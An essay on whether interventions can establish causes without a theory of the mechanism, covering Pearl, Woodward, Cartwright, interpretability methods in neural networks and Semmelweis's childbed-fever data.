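# Whether Interventions Can Establish Causes Without a Theory of the Mechanism

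## What it means to establish a cause by intervening

Scientists learn about causes by intervening as well as by observing. An intervention changes one variable in such a way that any change in a second variable can only come through the first. The barometer is the usual example of why interventions matter. A falling reading is a good sign of a coming storm, because a drop in atmospheric pressure both lowers the needle and brings the storm. Pushing the needle down with a finger does not affect the weather, which shows that the reading predicts the storm but does not cause it.

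Medicine, neuroscience and the study of artificial neural networks draw much of their causal knowledge from interventions, and philosophers of science have long disagreed about what such experiments prove. Interventionists hold that C causes E when some possible intervention on C would change E. On that view, one can know that a drug cures a disease without any idea how it works. Mechanists look for the mechanism, meaning the parts and activities that are organised to produce the behaviour in question. Many of them regard a causal claim as insecure, or at least unfinished, until someone has a theory of the mechanism, which explains how C produces E.

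### Observing a value and setting it

The standard notation for distinguishing observation from intervention comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. P(Y | X = x) is the probability of Y given that someone has observed X to have the value x, and P(Y | do(X = x)) is the probability of Y given that someone has intervened to set X to x. Pearl (2019), in *The Seven Tools of Causal Inference, with Reflections on Machine Learning*, calls the first "seeing" and the second "doing", and holds that no amount of passive observation alone can yield the second.

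A hypothetical example shows how much the probability of a storm can differ between observing a barometer reading and setting it. Suppose the pressure is low on 30 per cent of days, a storm follows on 80 per cent of low-pressure days and 10 per cent of other days, and the barometer is always accurate. The probability of a storm is then 0.8 after a low reading and 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.31 over all days. Now suppose someone tosses a coin each morning and turns the needle to "low" or "high" accordingly. The reading no longer depends on the pressure, so the probability of a storm is 0.31 whichever way the needle is set. In symbols, P(storm | reading = low) = 0.8, while P(storm | do(reading = low)) = P(storm) = 0.31.

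The notation also expresses the direction of causation, which correlation does not. *Learning and Testing Causal Models with Interventions* (2018) gives the example of a barometer, where setting the pressure changes the distribution of readings but setting the reading does not change the distribution of pressure. *Epidemiology, genetic epidemiology and Mendelian randomisation* gives a similar medical example. Stained fingers predict lung cancer because they are a sign of smoking, but scrubbing off the stain would not change anyone's risk.

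Pearl writes a causal system as a set of equations, one for each variable, with the causes on the right-hand side. Intervening on a variable means replacing its equation with a constant value and leaving all the other equations alone. Two systems can fit the same observations exactly and still imply different results from an intervention. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability*, an article by the philosopher James Woodward, gives such a pair. In the first system, Y = aX + U and Z = bX + cY + V, where U and V stand for whatever the model leaves out. In the second, the equation for Y is the same, but Z = dX + W, with d = b + ac and W = cU + V. The second equation for Z is the first with aX + U substituted for Y, so no pattern of correlation among X, Y and Z can distinguish the two systems. But intervening to raise Y by one unit changes Z by c in the first system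 and leaves Z unchanged in the second.

Observation can sometimes stand in for the experiment, at a price. Pearl takes a drug X, recovery Y and a third variable Z, the patient's gender, which affects both who takes the drug and who recovers. If Z is the only such variable, then

P(Y | do(X)) = Σ P(Y | X, Z = z) P(Z = z),

where the sum runs over the values of Z. One works out the recovery rate among those who took the drug separately for men and for women, and averages the two in the proportions of the whole population. The data cannot confirm the "if". In this example, Pearl writes, the answer rests entirely on the causal assumptions that the analyst brought to it.

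### Four conditions on an intervention

Lowering the atmospheric pressure would lower a barometer's reading, and a storm might well follow, but as Woodward points out in *Interventionist Theories of Causation in Psychological Perspective*, this would not test whether barometers cause storms. Requiring the experimenter to act freely does not solve the problem. Peter Menzies and Huw Price proposed in 1993 that A causes B when bringing about A would be an effective way for a free agent to bring about B. But an experimenter could check the pressure first and freely choose to set the needle to match it, and the needle and the storm would then go together as reliably as before.

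Woodward's remedy is to leave free action out and to say what causal properties the manipulation must have. Let I be whatever does the changing, for instance the hand on the needle or the doctor's act of giving a drug. I is an intervention on X with respect to Y if it meets four conditions, here in plain words:

1. I alone fixes the value of X, so that the earlier causes of X lose their hold on it.
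2. I does not reach Y by a route that bypasses X.
3. Nothing that causes I also affects Y by a route that bypasses X.
4. I leaves the other causes of Y as they were, apart from those that lie on the path from I through X to Y.

Holding a barometer's needle in place by hand meets the first condition, because the air pressure can no longer move it. An experimenter who uses the pressure to decide how to set the needle violates the third condition, because the pressure then influences both the setting and the storm. Deciding by coin toss avoids this problem. The fourth condition rules out other changes that would confound the comparison. If a hospital changes its patients' diet in the same week it introduces a new drug, anyone who compares recoveries before and after may attribute the diet's effect to the drug.

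The placebo effect shows how the second condition can fail in an experiment that looks sound. Suppose an experimenter gives patients a drug that has no effect on their disease, but they expect to get better and the expectation helps them recover. I is giving the drug, X is the drug in the body and Y is recovery. I changes X, but it also affects Y through the patients' expectations, which don't depend on X, so recovery goes up with treatment even though the drug does nothing. Randomly choosing who gets the drug would not help, because the treated patients would still expect to get better. Giving the comparison group an identical pill without the drug does help, because both groups then have the expectation and only one has the drug.

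Writers on the subject call an intervention surgical when it changes its target and nothing else that affects the outcome. To judge whether a manipulation is surgical, an experimenter needs prior causal knowledge about the intervention and its side effects, so critics have called the account circular. But none of the four conditions concerns whether or how X produces Y.

Interventionists do not require a human to carry out an intervention. A natural event can serve as one if it has the right causal properties. On this view, the moon's gravity causes the tides because the tides would change if something moved the moon, even though nobody can move it.

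Intervening on X may leave Y unchanged even if X is a cause of Y. In an example that Woodward uses, birth control pills raise the risk of thrombosis directly but also lower it by preventing pregnancy, which itself causes thrombosis. If the two influences cancelled exactly, intervening on the pill alone would not change the risk, but the pill would still be a cause in a legitimate sense. Woodward therefore separates a total cause, which changes Y when one intervenes on X alone, from a direct cause, which changes Y when one intervenes on X while further interventions hold the other variables fixed. To test whether the pill is a direct cause, one would hold pregnancy fixed and vary the pill.

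### What a mechanism is, and what knowing one adds

In *Thinking about Mechanisms* (2000), Machamer, Darden and Craver define mechanisms as "entities and activities organized such that they are productive of regular changes" from a starting condition to a finishing one. Entities are things, and activities are what they do. In their example, one nerve cell signals another by releasing molecules, which drift across a narrow gap and bind to receptors on the second cell. The binding changes the voltage across that cell's membrane. The organisation matters as much as the parts, because the molecules would not arrive if the cells did not lie close together.

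Stuart Glennan gave the other well-known definition slightly earlier, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* (2015) calls it arguably the first of the modern ones. He defines a mechanism underlying a behaviour as a complex system that produces the behaviour through the interaction of its parts according to "direct causal laws". Machamer and his co-authors object to the appeal to laws. Biologists know a good deal about how proteins bind to regions of DNA, for example, but no law describes the regularities of that binding. They also think that describing mechanisms in terms of interactions leaves out the activities, such as pushing, binding and releasing, by which one stage produces the next.

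In *Mechanisms and the Nature of Causation*, Glennan (1996) argues that two events are causally related when a mechanism connects them. He makes an exception for the fundamental laws of physics, which have no mechanism beneath them. On this account, the mechanism makes the causal claim true, which an interventionist could deny while accepting every mechanism that biologists have described.

Most obviously, a known mechanism adds an explanation. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, a falling barometer can be used to predict a storm but does not explain it. Asking for a mechanism means asking for at least some of the details between cause and effect. Machamer and his co-authors picture a mechanism as a chain, A → B → C, in which the arrows stand for activities. If nobody can name the activity that an arrow stands for, the explanation has a gap.

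In medicine, a mechanism may also bear on whether there is a causal relation at all. Trials supply difference-making evidence, which shows that E varies when C varies while other factors stay fixed or balanced. Parkkinen, Wallmann and Wilde (2018), in *An Introduction to Mechanisms*, argue that establishing a cause requires establishing both a correlation and the existence of some mechanism that can account for it. Knowledge of mechanisms can help settle which of two variables is the cause, or which third variables might be producing the correlation. But establishing that some mechanism exists requires much less than knowing its parts. Parkkinen and colleagues allow that trials alone can sometimes be enough, when several large, independent and well-designed studies consistently find a large effect, but they think this is rare.

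Interventionist and mechanist views overlap. Several mechanists, including Carl Craver, use interventionist terms to explain what it means for one part of a mechanism to act on another: one could change the second by intervening on the first. Woodward has proposed, among other conditions on models of mechanisms, that the rule describing each part should continue to hold under interventions. Interventionists disagree most sharply with philosophers who require a continuous physical process, such as a transfer of energy, between cause and effect. In the bacterium *E. coli*, lactose disables an agent that would otherwise block production of an enzyme that digests lactose. No energy or force passes from the lactose to the enzyme. Interventionists still count the lactose as a cause, because changing whether it is present changes whether the bacterium makes the enzyme, and Woodward says biologists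 appear to do the same. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Causation and Manipulability*, however, he leaves open whether laws and mechanisms give a better account of what it means to say that a drug causes recovery.

### Four questions to ask of an experiment

The objection to resting a causal claim on an intervention alone comes down to four questions, which one can put to any experiment.

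1. Did the intervention change only its target?
2. Is the variable that the experimenter changed the one that the claim names?
3. Will the result hold elsewhere?
4. Does the result tell us how the effect comes about?

The conditions above determine whether an intervention changed only its target, and the placebo effect is the standard example of how an intervention can fail them. In practice, an experimenter can guard only against side routes that somebody has thought of or that the experiment's design happens to block.

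An intervention without any side effects may still leave it unclear which variable it changed. A claim about dietary fat concerns a single variable, but removing fat from a meal means either replacing it with something else or serving fewer calories, and the effect on health may depend on that choice. A change that can be made in several ways, with different effects, is an ambiguous manipulation. A trial of "less fat" therefore gives a result for the particular meals people ate, and applying that result to fat in general requires further argument.

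Woodward's interventionist definition limits an effect to particular background circumstances. He defines the effect of changing X from x′ to x as the difference between the value Y would take under do(X = x) and the value it would take under do(X = x′), both in the same circumstances B. In other circumstances, the difference may be larger, smaller or zero, so a result may not hold elsewhere. According to Parkkinen and colleagues, extending a result from the people in a study to other people would be justified if the mechanism were sufficiently similar in both groups and no counteracting mechanism in the second group masked the effect.

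Their example of an adverse drug reaction shows how this can help. Abacavir, an HIV drug licensed in the United States in 1998, caused a life-threatening reaction in roughly 5 per cent of users, and at first doctors could not tell which patients were at risk. In 2002 researchers noted that several similar drug reactions work through molecules that present the drug, or a product of it, to the immune system. Following that lead, they found that the reaction occurred only in carriers of one gene variant, HLA-B*5701. Doctors now test for the variant before prescribing abacavir, and the reaction has become much less common. They could not have worked out which patients were at risk from the average rate of the reaction, however precisely a trial had measured it.

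A trial usually leaves most open the question of how an effect comes about. A trial of aspirin records who took the pill and whose headache went away, but nothing in between. In Parkkinen and colleagues' terms, such a study can be indirect evidence that some mechanism links pill and relief, but it is not normally evidence of how that mechanism works. Experimenters can study the steps in between with further experiments. If C is a step on the way from A to B, a study of whether A changes C is evidence about the mechanism from A to B.

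### Intervening inside a neural network

An artificial neural network is a computer program that turns one list of numbers into another through a series of layers. Each layer takes the numbers from the layer before, multiplies them by numbers called weights, adds up the products and applies a simple function to the sums, such as replacing every negative number with zero. Training sets the weights through many small automatic corrections on example data, after which they stay fixed. The numbers a layer computes are its activations, and these differ from one input to the next. In a language model, the input is text in numerical form, and the output is a probability for each possible next word or piece of a word. Since nobody chose the weights by hand, an engineer can read every number in the network and still not know what any of them is for. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries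 to find out. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) describes the field as a search for mechanisms in the philosophers' sense, and notes that its researchers often infer what a part does by intervening on it.

One such intervention is ablation, in which the researcher removes some activations, or replaces them with zeros or with their average over many inputs, and sees what behaviour the network loses. Activation patching instead copies activations from one run into another. A researcher might give a language model the words "The capital of Italy is" but, partway through, replace some of the activations with those the model computed earlier for "The capital of France is". If the answer shifts from Rome to Paris, the copied values caused the shift, because everything else in the run was the same. Interchange interventions, which are used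 to compare a network with an algorithm, are the same operation. A researcher can change any internal value to any number because the program stores each layer's activations in memory before using them in the next layer. The researcher can also run the same input again unchanged for an exact comparison. With human patients, as Pearl remarks, nobody can re-run the experiment to see how those who took a drug would have fared without it. It is harder to choose which values to overwrite. Williams and colleagues point out that the obvious parts of a network, such as the single units in a layer, often do not correspond to any recognisable function.

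## Whether every experiment presupposes a theory

An experimenter who changes X and then sees Y change has learned that X causes Y only if the change to X was an intervention. Whether it was an intervention is a causal question that the experiment's result does not answer. Some critics conclude that interventionism is circular, since it explains causes in terms of interventions and interventions in terms of causes. Mechanists often conclude instead that the experimenter was relying on a theory of the mechanism all along. The circularity is real, but it shows that the experimenter mostly needs to know about the manipulation, and only occasionally about how X produces Y.

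### One intervention after another

Interventionists require an intervention on a variable to be a cause of that variable, so their definition of a cause has to apply to the intervention too. Suppose a coin toss decides who receives a drug in a trial. The toss is an intervention on taking the drug only if it causes some patients to take it and others not to. On the interventionist definition, that means some intervention on the toss would change who takes the drug. An experimenter could check this by swapping in a coin with two heads and seeing whether every patient then takes the drug. But the swap is a good test only if it is an intervention on the toss, and the experimenter would need a further intervention on the swap to establish that, and so on without end.

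A second regress starts from the requirement that the toss affect recovery only through the drug. To check this, the experimenter could give everybody the drug, whatever the coin shows, and see whether recovery still varies with the toss. But giving everybody the drug is also an intervention, with its own requirements to check. In *Interdefining Causation and Intervention*, the philosopher Baumgartner sets out both regresses and concludes that if causation is what Woodward says it is, nobody could establish in a finite number of steps whether even two variables are causally connected.

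Woodward accepts that he defines causation by means of other causal notions. In his article for the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he says critics have understated the circularity, because an intervention must meet several causal conditions besides changing X. But he denies that the circle is vicious. To judge whether a manipulation meets his conditions, one needs causal knowledge about the manipulation, but one doesn't need to know already whether X causes Y. If one did, it would be hard to see how anybody ever learned about a cause from an experiment.

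This answers the complaint that an experiment assumes its own conclusion, but it does not stop the regress. Gijsbers and de Bruin (2013), in *How agency can solve interventionism's problem of circularity*, compare Woodward's definition of a cause with a definition of law. Suppose a law is a rule that the legislature has passed, and the legislature is the body that the laws authorise to pass rules. Someone who knew of no laws could not use this definition to find one. The definition might still be right, since the first legislature could have authorised itself in the first law it passed. Similarly, Woodward's definition could be right without explaining how anyone acquires a first piece of causal knowledge.

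Woodward answers that experimenters already have the knowledge they need, and that in a randomised trial the coin toss is plainly an intervention. Baumgartner agrees that people are as certain of this as they can be of any empirical matter, but he questions the source of that certainty. A buyer can recognise a gold ring by its price or the shop's reputation because someone can, in principle, check such signs against a chemical test. Nobody could check the signs of an intervention in the same way, because on Woodward's definition the test for an intervention never finishes. Baumgartner infers that our confidence about the coin toss rests on some other idea of cause, perhaps a probabilistic one, on which the toss causes the treatment because it comes earlier, the two are correlated and no third factor explains the correlation.

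The experimenter could simply assume that the toss is an intervention. Such an assumption can eliminate most of the causal structures that fit the data. In one of Baumgartner's examples, I, Y and Z are statistically independent of one another given X. Four causal structures fit these data. In one, I causes X, and X causes both Y and Z. In the other three, X causes I, so assuming that I is an intervention on X eliminates them. However, the conclusion is only as well supported as the assumption. Strandin (2020), discussing the argument in *Taking Control*, notes that different assumptions about which variables are interventions would select different structures from the same data.

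Gijsbers and de Bruin suggest that causal knowledge starts with action. A small child who pushes a cup off a table learns that pushing makes it fall without first establishing that the push was an intervention. This simple idea of causing does not cover events that nobody brings about, such as one rock dislodging another. They argue that the notion of an intervention suitably generalises it and keeps most of the child's earlier judgements true. They also cite evidence from developmental psychology that children's causal reasoning develops in roughly this way. Strandin agrees that acting can supply the first causal knowledge, but he thinks Woodward's account fails as a definition of causation and is more useful as a theory of what one may infer from an intervention. In *Methodology, ontology, and interventionism*, Woodward (2015) himself has come to defend the account as a contribution to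 method, not as a thesis about what causation ultimately is.

The regress is a weaker argument against trusting experiments than it first appears. Baumgartner calls intervening one of the most effective ways to uncover causal structures, and he says that the regresses disappear as soon as one defines causation differently or leaves it undefined. He is criticizing a definition of causation, so his argument gives no reason to distrust the coin toss. Moreover, every question in the regress, however far it continues, is about the toss, the swapping of the coin or some other manipulation, and none is about what the drug does inside the patient.

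### What randomisation and blinding contribute

The philosopher Nancy Cartwright is the source of the slogan "no causes in, no causes out", meaning that no method yields a causal conclusion unless some of its premises are causal. Cartwright (2011), in *A philosopher's view of the long road from RCTs to effectiveness*, shows where the causes go into a randomised trial by writing the ideal trial as a deduction:

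1. When an outcome is more probable in one group than in another, the difference has a causal explanation.
2. Apart from the treatment and its downstream effects, everything that affects the outcome has the same distribution in both groups.
3. The outcome is more probable in the treatment group.

If the outcome is more probable with treatment, and all the other causes have the same distribution in the treatment and control groups, then the treatment caused the outcome in at least some members of the treatment group. The statistics supply only the first premise. The second is a causal claim, and the conclusion does not follow without it.

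Other methods can reach causal conclusions by equally strict logic. Given the right assumptions, an economist can do so from records alone, but has to find support for those assumptions outside the study. Cartwright calls the randomised trial "self-validating" because its own procedures support its assumptions. Random assignment, blinding and supervision of how staff give the treatment make it more likely that the groups are alike apart from the treatment, and a large sample makes the observed frequencies a better guide to the probabilities.

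She adds that this support is no guarantee. Suppose that a small trial has 20 patients, 10 of whom carry an unknown gene that helps them recover, and that the experimenter randomly assigns 10 patients to each group. The chance that 7 or more of the carriers land in the same group is about 18 per cent. With 2,000 patients, of whom 1,000 are carriers, the chance that either group gets 53 per cent or more of the carriers is below 1 per cent. Randomisation therefore makes a large imbalance unlikely in a large trial, even when nobody knows that the gene exists. It cannot prevent differences that arise after the assignment, such as a doctor paying more attention to the patients on the new drug, which blinding is meant to prevent.

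To trust the procedures, the experimenter must still know that a patient's prospects do not influence the coin, that the nurses follow the list and that the dummy pill looks and tastes like the real one. These are causal facts, but they concern coins, nurses and pills rather than how the treatment works. Cartwright points out that researchers sometimes know enough about the mechanisms and the setting of a study to rule out strong unknown causes without randomising. Which approach gives better support in a given case depends on whether the procedures or this prior knowledge deserve more confidence.

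### Where background knowledge shades into theory

Background causal knowledge concerns the manipulation and its side effects, while a theory of the mechanism concerns how X affects Y. The two are easy to distinguish for many drugs. Woodward (2011) observes in *Mechanisms revisited* that people knew for many years that aspirin relieves headaches before anyone understood how. He adds that researchers generally accept that SSRI antidepressants help at least some patients but still disagree about how.

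The two kinds of knowledge are harder to separate when the effect acts back on the cause. In the late 1940s Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley were studying how the electric current across the membrane of a squid's giant nerve fibre depends on the voltage. They could not just set a voltage and measure the current, because feedback within the membrane soon changed the voltage. So they used a voltage clamp, a device that breaks the feedback by holding the voltage at a chosen value. Goodman-Wilson (2011), in *The Manipulated Mechanism*, asks how they could have known how to do this without some understanding of the mechanism. They had speculated about it at length in private, though none of their speculations quite predicted the data. They then declined to call their equations an explanation, and by Goodman-Wilson's account nearly twenty years passed before other researchers interpreted the equations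 causally. To make a clean intervention, Hodgkin and Huxley needed to know that feedback existed and how to interrupt it, which is partial knowledge of a mechanism but far less than a theory of how the membrane produces the current.

A negative result usually requires more knowledge of this kind than a positive one. Woodward's encyclopedia article describes a group of genes that produces a trait and a backup group that stays silent unless the first fails. A geneticist who disables the usual genes will see no change and may conclude that they don't contribute to the trait. A better experiment would keep the backup silent while switching the usual genes on and off, but only someone who suspects a backup would think of it. By contrast, if disabling a gene without directly altering anything else does change the trait, the gene is a cause whatever else the organism contains.

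It can also be hard to tell a side effect from a step in the mechanism. An intervention may alter other causes of Y only if they lie on the path from X to Y. Suppose blood pressure falls in patients who receive a heart drug. If the fall is part of how the drug works, the experiment is sound in this respect, but if it comes from the reassurance of being treated, it may be a flaw. According to Strandin, the philosopher Michael Strevens has argued that anyone who works through Woodward's conditions will either get stuck or find that the answer depends on whether X causes Y. In practice, another comparison often settles the matter. If blood pressure falls just as far in patients on the dummy pill, the drug is not responsible for the fall, and the experimenter has ruled out one possible step without a theory of how the drug works.

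A theory becomes much more important when the claim extends beyond the trial. Cartwright (2009) says in *What are randomised controlled trials good for?* that an ideal trial ensures that the treatment causes the outcome in the experiment, but leaves open where else it will do so. In her later article, she argues that predicting that a treatment will work in a new setting usually requires knowing that it reliably promotes the outcome across a range of circumstances, which a handful of trials cannot establish. It generally also requires some understanding of why the treatment has this power. Doctors can rely on the Heimlich manoeuvre to clear a blocked airway in almost anyone because it depends on structures that nearly all human bodies share.

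### Causation as a connecting process

A mechanist could accept all this and reply that it concerns only how people find causes, not what makes something a cause. On the second question, Glennan holds that two events are causally connected only when a mechanism connects them. The philosophers Wesley Salmon and Phil Dowe developed a stricter version of this idea. In their process theories, a cause must be linked to its effect by an unbroken path through space and time, along which energy, momentum or some other conserved quantity passes. When one billiard ball strikes another, the causal connection seems to lie in the collision itself, so apparently we don't need to ask what the second ball would have done if the first had missed.

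But a connecting process can be present without the causal relation an experimenter is looking for. Woodward borrows an example from Christopher Hitchcock in which a player chalks a cue and pots the eight ball. Some of the chalk passes to the cue ball and then to the eight ball, carrying energy and momentum. This connects the chalk to the eight ball's fall by the kind of process Salmon and Dowe describe, but the ball would have dropped without the chalk. To identify the cue's motion, and not the chalk, as the cause, one has to ask whether changing each would have made a difference to the ball's fall.

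Some causes also have no process connecting them to their effects. If a gardener fails to water a plant and it dies, nothing travels from the omission to the plant, but an intervention that made the gardener water it would have saved it. The same holds for double prevention, in which a cause works by stopping something that would have stopped the effect. Lactose starts enzyme production in *E. coli* this way. A process theorist must either deny that these are causes or broaden the idea of a process so much that it excludes very little.

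Interventionism can seem to count too many things as causes here. The plant would also have lived if an intervention had made a neighbour or a passing stranger water it, but few people would say that the stranger killed it. Woodward can reply that such relations differ in stability, meaning how far they would continue to hold if the background changed, and that people more readily call the stable ones causal. This explains why biologists have no qualms about calling the lactose case causal, but the stranger's omission still counts as a cause on the bare definition. Cartwright objects more generally to judging every causal claim by one criterion and would let different criteria matter in different cases. Woodward asks for a realistic case in which some other criterion clearly gives a better answer, and he thinks she has not supplied one.

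Fundamental physics poses a problem for both sides. Newton's theory of gravity, read as describing a force that acts instantly across empty space, predicts very accurately what would change if masses or distances changed, but it describes nothing between the masses that carries the force. Newton believed that something must carry it, but later physicists failed to find it and came to accept the theory without it. Glennan exempts the fundamental laws of physics from needing a mechanism. This weakens his account, because if the most basic causal relations hold without a mechanism, then having a mechanism cannot be what makes a relation causal in general.

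Interventionists face a problem in some parts of physics, where it is unclear what an intervention would be. Nothing outside the universe could change the state of the whole universe, and Pearl concludes that in a model of everything "causality disappears because interventions disappear". Entangled particles raise a different problem. A conservation law links their spins, so a hypothetical change to one spin implies a change in the other. But no experimenter can use one particle to control the other, and most physicists deny that either spin causes the other. Woodward can agree with them by requiring that an intervention be possible in some meaningful sense. Philosophers still disagree about whether fundamental physics describes causes at all.

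### What makes a counterfactual true

Interventionists explain causal claims using counterfactuals, which are statements about what would happen in circumstances that may never arise. Many philosophers think that something in the actual world must make a counterfactual true. On this view, if patients would recover when given a drug, that must be because of something about the drug and the patients, such as the laws of chemistry or the mechanisms in their bodies. The objection is that one could then explain causation directly in terms of those laws or mechanisms and leave interventions out.

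Woodward answers by distinguishing a scientific expectation from a metaphysical one. It is reasonable to expect that whenever a drug would help, some more basic biochemical fact explains why. It is a much stronger claim that one could describe that fact without saying what would happen under other conditions. Saying that a molecule blocks a receptor, for example, is partly saying what would have happened without the molecule. The objection therefore succeeds only if laws and mechanisms can be described without counterfactuals, and Woodward considers it an open question whether they can.

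Even if the objection succeeded, it would change little for experimenters. A mechanism may be what makes it true that aspirin relieves headaches, but people may still find out that it does by giving it to some patients and not to others.

### Mechanisms described by interventions

In the philosopher Jonathan Waskan's version of mechanism, as Woodward discusses it, someone who claims that C causes E asserts that some mechanism connects them, without having to say which. A person who knows no pharmacology can therefore correctly say that aspirin relieves headaches. Waskan also holds that causal claims are about what actually happens, whereas Woodward makes them depend on what would happen.

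Woodward returns to the chalk example to argue that a causal claim must assert more than the existence of a mechanism, since some mechanism does connect the chalk to the fall of the eight ball. He also argues that a description of a mechanism is largely a description of what makes a difference to what. Aspirin, for example, blocks the tunnel through which an acid reaches the active part of certain enzymes. These enzymes turn the acid into prostaglandins, which contribute to swelling and pain. Each step in this description implies the result of a possible experiment. Lowering prostaglandins in some other way should also reduce pain. There are two such enzymes, and one of them makes a form of prostaglandin that protects the stomach lining, so a drug that acted only on the other might relieve pain without upsetting the stomach.

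Waskan's example comes from the neurologist Jonathan Mink's theory of movement disorders. In simplified form, one brain region keeps a brake on the triggers for familiar movements, and another region, the striatum, releases the brake on the movement a person wants to make. If the striatum degenerates, the brakes stay on and movement becomes difficult. Waskan suggests that one could learn this from the parts and their connections, without observing that striatal damage and movement problems go together. Woodward replies that one cannot tell from the wiring alone what one region does to another. Mink relied on experiments that damaged particular structures in animals, and on recordings made while animals performed different movements. In Woodward's view, a mechanistic explanation contains "difference-making information all the way down", along with information about where the parts are and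 when they act.

A 1992 experiment by Anne Schlottmann and David Shanks suggests why both views appeal to people. They showed people displays in which one moving object seemed to hit another. They independently varied the timing of the apparent collision and whether the second object was more likely to move after a collision than without one. When asked whether one object seemed to have made the other move, people relied on the timing and ignored the statistics. When asked how necessary the collisions were for the movement, they relied mainly on the statistics. Woodward takes this as evidence that people have two ways of judging causes, which usually agree. Because the evidence is about how people judge causes, it does not settle which way is correct.

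Stathis Psillos had already tried to combine the two accounts in *A Glimpse of the Secret Connexion* (2004), and he gave counterfactuals priority. He argued that saying the parts of a mechanism interact means saying something about how one part would respond to changes in another, so mechanisms require counterfactuals. But counterfactual dependence may well exist without a mechanism.

Mechanisms are just as useful as evidence when counterfactuals are given priority. Long before anyone knew the molecular details, researchers had a rough idea that smoking causes cancer by depositing something harmful in the lungs. As Woodward points out, that idea implied that heavier smokers and people who inhale deeply should have more cancer, and that effective filters should reduce the risk. A hidden common cause of smoking and cancer might explain the correlation, but it would be a strange coincidence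 if it also produced all of these patterns. The vague theory of the mechanism therefore gave researchers some of the protection against hidden common causes that random assignment gives in a trial.

### Whether causes can be changed one at a time

Interventions can reveal how a mechanism works only if experimenters can intervene on its parts separately. Woodward calls a system modular when one can disrupt any one of its causal relations, by intervening on the variable it determines, without disrupting the others. If setting X also changed how Y responds to X, the experiment would measure a different system from the one the experimenter set out to study.

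Cartwright argues that modularity often fails. Her best-known example is a carburettor, in which the shape of a single chamber helps to fix several causal relations, so an engineer who reshapes the chamber to alter one will alter others as well. Woodward has suggested that mechanisms may count as distinct only if one can interfere with each separately, so a model that does not allow this has identified the mechanisms wrongly. This protects modularity, but only by treating any counterexample as a faulty model. An experimenter also cannot use it to tell in advance whether a given set of variables can be changed separately. Goodman-Wilson defends modularity at length, but he also describes methods for working as if parts were independent when they are not, including the voltage clamp.

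Some variables cannot be changed independently of each other, even in principle. Suppose that a mental state cannot change unless the brain state underlying it changes too. Nobody could then intervene on the mental state alone, because every attempt would also alter the brain state, which can affect behaviour separately. Baumgartner infers that, on Woodward's definition of causation, mental states never cause actions. Anyone who finds that conclusion absurd has to reject either the definition or the assumption about how mental states depend on brain states.

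When nature does not permit a surgical change, interventionists rely on a theory or a model, as they do with the moon and the tides. Moving the moon might well require some other massive object, whose own gravity would disturb the tides directly. Woodward concedes that a surgical intervention may be physically impossible here, but he thinks it is enough that Newton's theory lets us work out what the tides would do if the moon's position changed and nothing else did. Pearl similarly replies to Cartwright that he requires only symbolic modularity, since one can always change one equation on paper and leave the rest alone. Strandin objects that this obscures the connection between an operation on a model and a change in the world. Because no one has performed the experiment, the claim about the tides also rests on a theory. But that theory is Newton's, which gives the strength of the moon's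 pull at any distance without explaining how the pull crosses the space between.

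## Childbed fever and heart-rhythm drugs

In medicine, patients can die because doctors insist on a theory of the mechanism or because they rely on one. In the late 1840s, most European obstetricians rejected evidence that doctors could prevent childbed fever by washing their hands in a chlorine solution, partly because they found the proposed explanation hard to believe. In the 1980s, doctors gave people recovering from heart attacks drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, because it seemed obvious that this would prevent deaths. A randomised trial then found that patients given one of two such drugs died more than twice as often as patients given a placebo.

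### Handwashing in Vienna

Childbed fever is an infection that can follow childbirth, and in the 1840s it killed many of the women who gave birth in Vienna's free maternity hospital. The hospital had two clinics, and from October 1840 medical students trained only in the first and midwives only in the second. Ignaz Semmelweis, an assistant physician in the first clinic, published the death counts in his 1861 book *The Etiology, Concept and Prophylaxis of Childbed Fever*. Handwashing with chlorine began in the first clinic in mid-May 1847.

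| Year | Deaths in the first clinic (medical students) | Deaths in the second clinic (midwives) |
|---|---|---|
| 1841–46 | 1,989 of 20,042 (9.9%) | 691 of 17,791 (3.9%) |
| 1846 alone | 459 of 4,010 (11.4%) | 105 of 3,754 (2.8%) |
| 1847 | 176 of 3,490 (5.0%) | 32 of 3,306 (1.0%) |
| 1848 | 45 of 3,556 (1.3%) | 43 of 3,219 (1.3%) |

The clinics admitted women on alternate days, except that the first clinic took everyone who arrived between Friday and Sunday afternoon. Lynøe, Juth and Eriksson (2025), in *The disservice of publishing preliminary results based on a premature hypothesis*, call this allocation almost random. One would expect the two groups to be similar in age, number of earlier births and complications. The difference in deaths before 1847 was therefore good evidence that something about the first clinic was killing women, but the clinics differed in many ways. Semmelweis had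 women in the first clinic give birth lying on their sides, as they did in the second. He also asked the priest who visited dying patients to stop ringing his bell and to avoid the first clinic's wards, in case he was frightening the other women. Neither change reduced the deaths.

In March 1847 Semmelweis learned that a colleague, Jakob Kolletschka, had died after a student's knife pricked his finger during an autopsy. Kolletschka's body showed the same kinds of inflammation as those of women who had died of childbed fever. Semmelweis inferred that particles from the corpse had entered Kolletschka's blood. Doctors and students regularly came to the maternity ward after autopsies, and their hands still smelled of corpses after washing with soap. If they were carrying the same particles to their patients, destroying the particles should reduce the deaths.

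In May, 36 of 294 women in the first clinic died (12.2 per cent). From June to December, 56 of 1,841 died (3.0 per cent). Semmelweis wrote that this was below the second clinic's rate, but his own figures show that the second clinic lost only 1.0 per cent of its patients that year. The first clinic did not match the second clinic's rate until 1848, when it had two months without a death.

His theory was partly wrong, and the error did harm. At first he required people to wash their hands with chlorine only when they entered the ward, and with soap between patients, because he thought that hands could not pick up more particles from corpses there. In October 1847 a woman with cancer of the uterus took the bed where the doctors began their rounds, and eleven of the twelve women then giving birth died. Semmelweis concluded that decaying matter from a living body could also cause the disease,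 and he made the examiners use chlorine after any examination that might contaminate their hands. Childbed fever is caused by bacteria, which chlorine kills as well as removing traces of corpses. The fall in deaths was therefore evidence that handwashing worked, but not that Semmelweis had correctly identified what on the hands caused the disease.

### How good the comparison was

Semmelweis was comparing deaths before and after a change, but the second clinic helped him allow for other changes at the same time, because anything that affected the whole hospital should have affected that clinic too. The second clinic's death rate halved between 1846 and 1848, so the handwashing probably did not cause all of the first clinic's improvement. But if the first clinic's death rate had fallen only in the same proportion, about 5.5 per cent of its patients, or roughly 190 women, would have died in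 1848, whereas 45 did.

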